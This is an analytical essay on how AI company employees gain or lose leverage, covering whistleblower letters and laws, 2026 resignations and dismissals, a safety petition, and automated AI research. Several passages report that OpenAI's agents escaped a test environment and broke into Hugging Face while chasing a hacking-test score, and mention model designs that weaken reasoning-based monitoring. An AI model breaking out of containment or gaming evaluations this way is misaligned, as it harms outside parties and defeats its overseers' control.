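On June 4, 2024, thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind, one of them still there, according to VentureBeat. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- not to ban criticism of the company over risks, or punish it by withholding vested economic benefits
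- to give current and former employees an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation
- to let them raise such concerns in public too, as long as they protected trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The last commitment is the hardest for a company to accept, because it would have to tolerate leaks whenever an employee could say that the official channels had failed, and the two sides would often disagree about whether they had. The signatories asked for it because a company can otherwise run a complaints process that never leads to anything.

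Some readers thought the letter lacked detail. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had launched a version of GPT-4 in its search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. But the signatories were still bound by the confidentiality agreements they had accepted as a condition of working at OpenAI. After the release in May, former employees could call the company reckless, but the details that might have proved it were often still confidential.

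It is hard to find a change that the letter caused. OpenAI had dropped its main restrictions on criticism twelve days before the letter. The letter addressed the whole industry, but DeepMind's lifelong ban on disparagement was still in place in 2026. The letter had more success as an argument for legislation, and supporters of whistleblower bills still cite it.

### Former employees and OpenAI's restructuring

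In December 2024 OpenAI announced a restructuring plan under which its nonprofit would have given up control of the business. Elon Musk was already suing the company for abandoning its original purpose. On April 11, 2025, twelve former employees asked the judge in that case for permission to file a brief against the plan (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). Most of them, including Kokotajlo, had worked on safety or policy.

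One of the twelve, Todor Markov, called Altman "a person of low integrity" in a sworn declaration and said Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew of the exit agreements. Markov believed OpenAI had used its charter, which sets out its commitments to the public, to "attract and retain idealistic talent". Hirschman similarly suspected that leaders promote loyalty to avoid both complaints and departures.

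Markov worked for Anthropic by then, which is some reason to discount what he said. But he told Goldman that a large part of his life savings was in OpenAI equity, and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won. Under the old exit terms, fear of losing those shares could have kept him quiet. Once OpenAI could no longer threaten to take them, owning them made his criticism more believable, because he was speaking against his financial interest.

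Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the former employees' brief. She ruled that it made factual claims and did not help with the legal questions she had to decide at that stage.

They had a better chance with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose approval OpenAI needed. On April 23, nine former employees and more than 20 other people signed a letter asking the two officials to halt the plan. Five of the nine had also joined the brief. Goldman (2025) reported in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* that OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of the year to receive all of a $40 billion investment, so even a delay would have been expensive.

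Twelve days after the letter, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. NBC News' *OpenAI says nonprofit will retain control of company, bowing to outside pressure* (2025) credited civic leaders and former employees. OpenAI (2025) wrote in its own letter to California's attorney general that its board had made the decision after consulting civic leaders and both attorneys general. It did not mention the former employees in explaining the decision.

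OpenAI most likely changed its plan because the attorneys general could refuse to approve it. The timing suggests that the former employees' letter had some influence, but twelve days is very short for a letter to reverse a restructuring of that size, and talks with the attorneys general must have begun earlier. A coalition of California charities, foundations and labour groups had also asked the state to stop the plan. The former employees probably helped by explaining why the nonprofit's control mattered and by attracting press coverage, but nothing published shows that the result would have been different without them.

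In October 2025, OpenAI completed a revised restructuring under which the nonprofit appoints the company's directors and owns about a quarter of its shares. Musk's case ended in May 2026, when a jury found that he had sued too late (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, so no court has ruled on the former employees' main argument.

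### What whistleblower law changes

Kokotajlo relied on the press because the law offered him very little protection. American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and the risks that worried him were not illegal. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act also covers warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only from government employees. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe protection for private employees as a patchwork that generally doesn't cover AI safety warnings.

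A whistleblower law can lower the expected cost of speaking up by compensating employees who are dismissed and by deterring companies from dismissing them. Suppose an engineer expects a 40% chance of dismissal for reporting a danger and would lose $1 million in pay and shares, for an expected cost of $400,000. If the law lets dismissed whistleblowers recover everything they lost, but only half of them can prove retaliation, the expected cost falls to $200,000. If the prospect of a lawsuit also halves the chance of dismissal, it falls to $100,000. In Gehlbach's terms, the law subsidizes voice as loyalty does, except that legislators rather than employees provide the subsidy.

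In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that her former colleagues will have noticed this.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first American law written to protect AI employees who report dangers. It forbids developers of the most advanced AI models from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can deal with it. It also bars contracts that would prevent those reports. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and pass reports to their directors every quarter.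 This resembles the second demand in "Right to Warn", although under the letter's proposal the channel would also reach an independent organisation.

The law has serious gaps. It protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who comes across a problem while working on something else is not covered. Winshell (2025) blamed late amendments for narrowing who qualifies (*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). Unless the developer has broken SB 53 itself, the danger must also be catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law does not protect anyone who goes to a journalist, so a company could probably still ask a departing employee for much of the silence that OpenAI asked of Kokotajlo.

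A report may achieve nothing even if the law protects the employee who makes it. SB 53 lets the attorney general fine a large developer for breaking the law's rules on safety reporting, but it gives no power to stop the release of a dangerous model. Whistleblower protection makes it safer for employees to speak up, but it adds to their leverage only if the official who receives their report can do something the company wants to avoid, as the attorneys general could in 2025.

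Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a broader federal proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. It would protect AI employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a "substantial and specific" danger, even if the danger is not catastrophic and no one has broken the law. The bill would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force these disputes into private arbitration. Critics might fear that the "substantial and specific" standard would turn ordinary disagreements over a product launch into whistleblower cases. Sayidali and colleagues, who support the bill, answer that federal law has used the same wording for decades.

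In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, but also covered contractors. This gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, because Congress passes a defence bill almost every year, usually in December. The proposal had not become law by the end of September. By then, efforts to pass binding AI safeguards had stalled in Congress, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

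Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that senators were drafting a bill that would override state AI laws. Safety staff in California would have less protection than they have now if the bill covered the whistleblower provisions of SB 53 and Congress did not pass a federal replacement.

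## Petitions, resignations and dismissals at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Most of the best-known critics of OpenAI in 2024 and 2025 spoke after leaving the company. In 2026 people who still worked at OpenAI and Anthropic said similar things in public, and for part of the year their executives agreed with them, which makes it hard to tell how much leverage the employees had. The agreement had limits, though. In October OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety.

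### The February resignations

Two researchers resigned within three days of each other in February and publicly explained why, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. One was Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who planned to study poetry after leaving. In a two-page letter with footnotes, he warned of several connected crises, of which AI was only one, and said he had constantly felt "pressures to set aside what matters most".

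Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, announced in *The New York Times* that she was resigning for a narrower reason, the introduction of advertisements into ChatGPT. OpenAI had promised to label the ads and keep them from influencing the chatbot's answers, but she expected the advertising business to give the company strong incentives to override its own rules.

That week the press also reported that OpenAI had dissolved a seven-person team whose job was to keep the company's work true to its founding mission, and that it had dismissed the safety executive who had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT.

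Neither resignation put much pressure on management. Hitzig's complaint was specific, but OpenAI had already started on the advertisements, and losing one researcher was unlikely to outweigh a new source of income. Sharma's reported reasons included no demand that Anthropic could easily have met. He also meant to become "invisible", which would end his voice from outside the company. Tech Brew's writer doubted that employees who "gesture vaguely at existential concerns" and then disappear would slow anyone down. That is a fair criticism of Sharma's letter but not of Hitzig's article, which named a product and explained how advertising money might corrupt it.

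### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were trying to improve their score on a test of hacking skills. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier".

The statement asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development here means AI systems increasingly designing their own successors. Beatrice Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the statement did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told her that the signatories he had spoken to wanted to be able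 to pause later, rather than to pause now.

The GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the list on the day the statement came out, when it had 1,134 signatories (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

| Employer | Signatories on July 28 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

The total later reached 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison. OpenAI's share seems to have stayed about the same. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three employees OpenAI later dismissed, puts the company's final number at 394, or 30%.

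This is less of a success for employee organising than it looks, because company leaders head the list of signatories. They include Dario Amodei and at least four other co-founders of Anthropic; OpenAI's chief scientist, chief research officer and head of safety; and the chief scientist of Meta's AI division. Further down are people who had publicly fallen out with their employers or soon would, including Jan Leike and Todor Markov, who had both left OpenAI for Anthropic, and Sofia Liguori, who resigned from DeepMind in October.

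Both companies supported the idea. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In a statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the company accepted that the world might one day need to pace AI development. Anthropic had gone further in June, when it called for an internationally coordinated way to pause.

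The petition is weak evidence that staff can prevail over management, because executives helped write it and signed it, and it asked the government, rather than their own companies, to act. They also gave up nothing immediately by signing. On August 28, a month after the petition, OpenAI began training a model much more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model, and the text gave signatories no grounds to object.

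The executives may have been sincere. Axios described their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down, but a company that slows down alone loses to its competitors. An executive who believes this can honestly ask the government to restrain the whole industry while continuing to race. More than a thousand worried employees make that request more persuasive in Washington. Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI signatories, compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", and a chief executive who wants a treaty could use that quotation to argue for one.

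Employees also had less to fear because managers were signing too. About 24% of the July signatories, or 267 people, still withheld their names from the public even though their own bosses supported the statement, compared with about half of the early signatories of that year's letter on military limits. The lower risk probably explains the difference.

Employees may have had more influence before the petition existed. According to the letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, Jasmine Wang coined the term "pacing" while working on safety at OpenAI. If so, an employee supplied an idea that OpenAI's executives and their rivals adopted, and she seems to have done it by persuasion, without threatening to leave. The signatures may also become useful if the government builds the tools and a company then refuses to slow down, because its staff could point to what their leaders signed.

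The evidence is weaker that the petition led to the training pauses OpenAI and Anthropic announced that summer. Beatrice Nolan later described the pauses as partly a response to employees' growing concern, but Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who had signed the petition in July, resigned from Anthropic in early September. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, mostly at OpenAI. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026) describes a post in which he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no competitor would be as careful.

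Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from making the company seem more valuable. This is a good answer to people who dismiss warnings of extinction as advertising for powerful products, particularly as Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public. He did still own shares in OpenAI, which gave him a financial reason to criticise Anthropic, but he also criticised OpenAI despite having a financial reason not to.

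Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected that the pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners. Curi therefore overstated the case in describing the post as an attack on Anthropic's safety practices. Coxon also thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped his colleagues justify pressing ahead, and Shaya Zarkesh said much the same after leaving Anthropic.

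Anthropic could have done little to keep someone with that objection, short of leaving the AI race, so his resignation is a poor test of whether threatening to leave can change a particular decision. It had a more interesting effect on the people who stayed.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligent AI and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Marks said he was speaking for himself, not for Anthropic.

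It was unusual for senior employees to say on the record that a colleague who had just quit in protest was correct, but the opinions themselves were not new. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%, or 10% when the question specified losing control of advanced AI.

Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within days. It alarmed members of Congress, according to Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, asked Coxon to testify at an October hearing on a package of AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The heads of AI companies then added to the attention by calling for a slowdown themselves, according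 to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (2026).

That was a small concession from Amodei, who had signed the petition six weeks earlier. Coxon reached a very large audience, but binding safeguards remained stalled in Congress that month, and there is little sign so far that his warning changed what either company did.

### How one departure can help others speak

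In East Germany in 1989, emigration and protest grew together instead of one replacing the other. Hirschman tried to explain why in a 1993 study.

Most of the emigrants had decided privately to leave, but their departure became very public. Thousands crowded into West German embassies in neighbouring countries and were filmed by Western television, which most East Germans could watch. Hirschman thought the sight shook the more loyal citizens into acting, because the country they wanted to keep was emptying. At demonstrations in Leipzig, some people chanted that they wanted to leave, and others began to answer that they were staying. Those who stay are more troublesome for a government, because it can't get rid of them by opening the border.

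This account also fits Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim's finding that protest first rose and then fell as emigration increased, because emigrants take with them the friendships and contacts that protesters need to organise.

A hypothetical example shows the same pattern. Suppose a company has 100 critics, each with a 10% chance of speaking out if nobody leaves, and each critic who leaves raises that chance by one percentage point for those who remain.

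- If nobody leaves, 10 people speak.
- If 20 leave, 80 remain with a 30% chance each, so about 24 speak.
- If 45 leave, 55 remain with a 55% chance each, so about 30 speak.
- If 80 leave, 20 remain with a 90% chance each, so only 18 speak.

Coxon was one person leaving a company where at least 533 people had signed the petition, so Anthropic was presumably near the beginning of such a curve. He had already made the accusation and taken most of the attention, so a colleague who agreed needed less nerve to confirm it. Saying nothing had also become less comfortable, because outsiders wanted to know whether he was exaggerating.

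Hubinger and Marks were replying directly to Coxon, so his resignation clearly prompted their posts. But he may not have made speaking much safer for them, because both led safety teams, Hubinger had already signed the July statement, and their chief executive publicly held similar views about the danger. Neither opposed a particular Anthropic decision. Their posts show that the company would tolerate gloomy opinions from senior researchers, but a junior engineer who wanted to stop a product launch could not safely assume the same treatment.

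The comparison with East Germany has another weakness. The exodus frightened the East German government partly because the economy needed the workers who were leaving, whereas Anthropic lost one employee who had worked there for four months. His absence could hardly have mattered to the company, so any effect his resignation had came from what he said and who agreed with him.

### Did researchers change OpenAI's policies?

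In an article from early October, Curi concluded that some researchers had become nearly as influential as Altman or Amodei in setting the terms of the debate over AI regulation. Curi's main evidence was Greg Brockman's cancelled donation and OpenAI's support for the two state bills. OpenAI instead attributed its policy positions to advances in its technology.

These explanations predict different things. If the technology caused the changes, OpenAI should have become friendlier to regulation as its models grew more capable, whatever its staff said, and other companies with similar models should have moved in the same direction. If the staff caused them, the changes should have come after their complaints and addressed them.

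The cancelled donation fits the staff explanation better, because researchers had criticised the group that was going to receive it. The political backlash against AI is also an obvious reason to cancel a political donation, while a more capable model is not.

Employees' role in the two bills is harder to judge. OpenAI had good reason to accept independent audits after its agents had broken into another company, even if no employee had asked for audits. It also backed California's auditing bill only at the last minute, which would make sense if it expected some regulation anyway and wanted a say in the details.

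Employees who claim credit for a change have an interest in exaggerating their part in it. But a source close to the Trump administration, who had no wish to flatter them, gave Curi a similar account, saying that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that it no longer led on policy. This makes the employees' claim somewhat more believable, although the source was judging from outside and may have wanted to push executives into ignoring their staff. A White House official disagreed about the company, calling it an incredible partner.

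OpenAI and its researchers could also both be right. Researchers usually see what a new model can do before executives do. If researchers explained the danger and executives then changed their minds, both the technology and the staff caused the change, and nobody needed to threaten to leave.

Curi also reported that researchers had complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. But Anthropic itself had refused the Pentagon's terms, so it is hard to know how much difference the researchers made.

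On this evidence, the staff probably deserve much of the credit for the cancelled donation and some for the change on regulation. The comparison with Altman goes too far, because OpenAI could still dismiss researchers who displeased it and had just dismissed three of its safety staff when Curi's article came out.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. When *The Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on October 1, OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. On October 8 they published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. The company replied the next day that it had dismissed them for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found violations of clear policies, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI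 fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not describe any of the violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). The employees gave three quite different accounts.

Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, an independent organisation that the company had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The letter says that OpenAI was still working out its policies during the unprecedented investigation, and that he had tried to follow them as they stood.

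Balesni had been working with people at other companies on a commitment to keep advanced models monitorable. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can read it for signs that a model is planning something it should not. Some new designs could make this monitoring much harder. Such a commitment requires talking to competitors. The letter says Balesni did so with the knowledge of board members and senior executives, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

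OpenAI told Wang that she had accessed an executive's email. The letter says she had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, and had clicked on a sensitive message by accident because her inbox and the executive's appeared as one. She says she reported this to the executive within minutes.

The three also denied leaking information for an article in *The Information* about a technique that might make Astra harder to monitor. They pointed out that the article had damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Colleagues were also repeating a rumour about a board-level memo, but the letter says OpenAI never raised it with them.

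Outsiders can't settle this from what the two sides have published. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping secrets, and safety researchers who work with competitors and auditors handle a lot of them. It may also have had legal reasons for not giving details about former employees. The admission that policies were changing during the investigation is consistent with an honest mistake, a real violation, or a company that used unclear rules as an excuse. Balesni's explanation is a conclusion about OpenAI's motives that the facts in the letter don't prove. But OpenAI has called its policies clear without saying what they were, and it has asked its staff to accept that on trust.

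The letter did not ask OpenAI to rehire its authors. It asked the company to do three things:

- keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, which Altman had made on September 12
- stop developments that would make models harder to monitor
- reaffirm that staff may raise concerns, and set out how they may work with outside safety organisations

According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said it had not abandoned its safety commitment. The promise about auditors is specific enough to check, so it will be a better guide to the company's intentions than either side's description of the dismissals.

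### Why a dismissal can silence people whatever its motive

Before October, an OpenAI employee who needed to discuss a dangerous model with an outside evaluator might have put the chance of losing her job over it at 1%. If she stood to lose $3 million in pay and unvested shares, the expected cost was $30,000.

After the dismissals she is 90% sure that OpenAI is telling the truth, in which case her risk is still 1%. But if OpenAI is punishing people for this kind of work, she thinks her risk is 20%. Her overall risk is now

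0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%,

and the expected cost has nearly tripled to $87,000. If she is only 70% sure, the risk is 6.7% and the cost is about $200,000. Either way she believes the company is probably honest, and she still has good reason to keep quiet.

The figures are invented, but they illustrate why OpenAI's denial could not remove the problem even if it was true. Employees have to act on what they can see, and they saw three safety staff lose their jobs at once for reasons nobody would specify. If OpenAI published the rules and said which ones the three had broken, the same colleague could follow them and her risk would fall back towards 1%. The letter's request for clear procedures therefore matters more to the remaining staff than the argument over motives.

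Gehlbach's model implies that leaders gain when organising becomes riskier, so OpenAI's managers may not rush to provide this reassurance. But safety staff are also supposed to find problems that managers don't know about. A company whose agents have just broken into another firm is worse off if its researchers report the next incident more slowly, or decide that an awkward call with an auditor isn't worth the risk.

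Employees therefore learned nearly opposite things from Coxon's resignation and the October dismissals. A resignation in protest reveals that a colleague is unhappy, which can encourage others who feel the same. A dismissal also removes a possible critic, but colleagues mainly learn from it how the company might treat them. It can still backfire if they are angry enough. Wang urged OpenAI's employees to take a stand and warned that they could be next.

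According to the letter, former colleagues had become afraid to speak. The people who wrote it were well placed to hear this, but they also had a stake in its being true. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported on October 3 that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, had resigned and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies should run like nuclear plants. His departure doesn't show whether the letter's claim is true either, because someone who leaves in order to speak might have found it too risky to speak from inside, or might have wanted a larger audience.

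The three ended their letter, which asked for clearer rules, with "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Employees had posted that slogan in November 2023 to bring back their chief executive, when almost the whole company threatened to move to Microsoft. The three no longer worked at OpenAI, so they could not threaten to leave.

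## Whether automated research weakens the threat to leave

If AI learns to do their work, OpenAI's employees could lose the leverage they get from threatening to leave, even if they aren't dismissed as the three safety researchers were. In May 2026 Lovely said that researchers at the leading companies were irreplaceable for now but were spending their time trying to make themselves obsolete. If they succeed, they will lose their leverage before everyone else does, so Lovely urged them to think about how to use it while they have it.

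Automated research could instead strengthen the threat to leave, at least for a while. If AI multiplies what each researcher gets done, a company may lose more when one leaves.

### What a better fallback does to the bargain

In Gehlbach's model, automation raises the company's fallback, qL, because the company can do more without its staff. Take the staff in the second row of the first table, whose outside option (qC) and cost of organising (w) are both 0.2. When qL is 0.1, they organise and win a policy of 0.55. If AI raises qL to 0.5, their half of the surplus falls from 0.35 to 0.15, which is less than the cost of organising. They no longer organise, and the leaders offer them a policy of 0.2.

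Most of that fall comes suddenly or just before the end. As qL rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the policy falls gradually from 0.55 to 0.4. Just past that point, a campaign is no longer worthwhile, and the policy drops abruptly to 0.2. Staff who judge their strength by their last campaign could badly overestimate how well the next one will go.

Researchers with excellent job offers resemble the third row, where qC is 0.6 and the leaders offer 0.6 without any campaign. A rise in qL doesn't hurt them at first, because the leaders are only matching what a rival would give. But the leaders keep 0.4 under that deal, so once qL passes 0.4, they would rather let these researchers go.

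If this is right, delay favours the company. Google agreed in May to talks about recognising a union at DeepMind, and the staff still had not voted by the start of December. Nothing suggests that Google was waiting for better AI, but seven months is a long time if the staff's leverage may last only a year or two.

Any concessions staff win also need to last after staff lose their leverage. Google made its promise about weapons in 2018 and removed it in 2025, and Lovely considers unenforceable promises to be marketing. Staff who expect to become replaceable should therefore prefer concessions that somebody else can enforce later, such as a law or a contract that gives outside auditors access. A halt to automating research would protect their leverage most directly, but Lovely doubts they could get one because automated research is what their employers want most.

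### How much research AI does

Before going public, Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. In the third quarter each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as the 2024 average, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026).

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also tried to measure something closer to replacement. It used its own models to rate how much of its AI research and development Claude led, under human supervision, rather than just helped with. The estimated share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, the figure reported in Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

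METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, looked at results instead of tasks. It spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying the performance of released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and is 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't tell which parts of the work still depend on people.

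Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about itself in October. The safety report for its latest model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. AI was automating some components, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google attributed the model's unusually good score to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

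Weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile. AI might have sped up particular steps, such as debugging, but not yet the whole process, or the situation might have changed in those few weeks. The October report is better evidence because it assessed the question directly, whereas an executive in an interview has reason to make his company sound ahead.

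The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to take over the remaining human work soon. One of its authors is Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024. In August he gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. In November, after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that one would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

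### Why 90% of the code isn't 90% of the staff

The 90% figure is a share of a total that has grown since 2024. If each engineer contributes 45 times as much code as in 2024 and people write the remaining 10%, then people write about 4.5 times as much as they did in 2024. Anthropic's engineers probably don't type that much more, so the count evidently measures the volume of code much better than it measures human effort.

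Writing code is also only part of the job. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has examined how far extra code speeds up research when other work is the bottleneck. Suppose an engineer spends half the week writing code and half deciding what to build, checking it and interpreting results, and every project needs the two in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, the engineer would finish only twice as many projects. One suggestion in the discussion of Kwa's analysis is that teams now test many more ideas in code but find good ones about as often as before.

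Anthropic's research and engineering staff has also more than doubled each year since 2022, on average, which doesn't suggest that the company needs fewer people. The 26% figure is more worrying for employees than the 90% one, because leading a piece of work includes some decisions that coding doesn't. But people still supervise the work that Claude leads, and somebody who supervises ten such projects may be harder for the company to lose than somebody who used to run one.

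### When AI makes a departure more expensive

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much AI must be helping each researcher if it has doubled Anthropic's overall progress:

1. Models improve through more computing power and through better methods. If better methods alone account for the doubling, Anthropic must be improving its methods about two to three times as fast as before.
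2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, making discoveries three times as fast with the same computing power takes nine times the labour, because the required increase is the square of the speed-up. The range is therefore roughly four to nine.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which pushes the requirement to perhaps ten.

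Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold. Cotra compares this to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have matched it with any amount of hiring.

A researcher who leaves under these conditions takes away ten times as much work as before. This harms progress less than it suggests, because the remaining colleagues can use the researcher's computing power. In Cotra's model, if one of 100 equally productive researchers leaves, the company finds better methods about 0.5% more slowly, with or without AI. But 0.5% of much faster progress is worth more money, so the researcher has more leverage over a contract whose value stays fixed at $200 million.

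A whole group's leverage could rise further and then collapse. Suppose a research group wants its company to give up a contract worth $100 million a year (all the figures are invented).

| Stage | Annual value with the group | Annual value without it | Loss if the group leaves | Company's fallback (qL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100 million | $40 million | $60 million | 0.4 |
| AI multiplies the group's work | $300 million | $60 million | $240 million | 0.2 |
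| AI does most of the work alone | $300 million | $270 million | $30 million | 0.9 |

In the first stage, the company would keep the contract and lose the group. In the second, it would give up the contract, and in the third it would keep the contract again. The group produces as much in the third stage as in the second, but the company no longer needs the group.

Fourie, in *AI and the Research Team*, derives a similar rise and fall for the size of research teams. AI makes research cheaper, so laboratories take on more of it, but it also takes over tasks that people can reduce to explicit procedures, so each project needs fewer people. As automation increases, the best team size therefore has at most one peak. If every task can be automated, that peak typically comes when AI already does nearly all of them. The model covers how many people a laboratory wants, not how much leverage they have,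 but if leverage follows the same path, staff might feel they have the most leverage shortly before they lose it.

AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* applies the idea of bottlenecks to the whole economy, and likewise assumes that AI doesn't replace all human labour. That assumption matters a lot here because the companies are trying to replace all human labour in AI research.

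Employees could still have leverage even after a company reaches the AI Futures Project's milestone of a superhuman AI researcher. A company reaches it when it would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. Real companies have both, however. Suppose AI alone produced 100 units of research, the best people without AI produced 90, and the two together produced 300. The company would have passed the milestone and would still lose two thirds of its output if its researchers left. But the researchers would have less time to use that leverage, because AI that good would probably keep improving.

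### Who would lose leverage first

Ordinary software engineers are the most exposed to automation. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* reports that by June 2026 Anthropic rated Claude's code as roughly equal to its employees' and expected it to be better within the year. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) sets a separate milestone for this group, the "automated coder", defined as AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

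Engineers could also become easier to replace as their firm-specific human capital loses value. It used to take years to learn which parts of the code people are afraid to change. An AI agent that can read the entire codebase and the records of past failures may learn much of this quickly, though it would miss whatever nobody wrote down.

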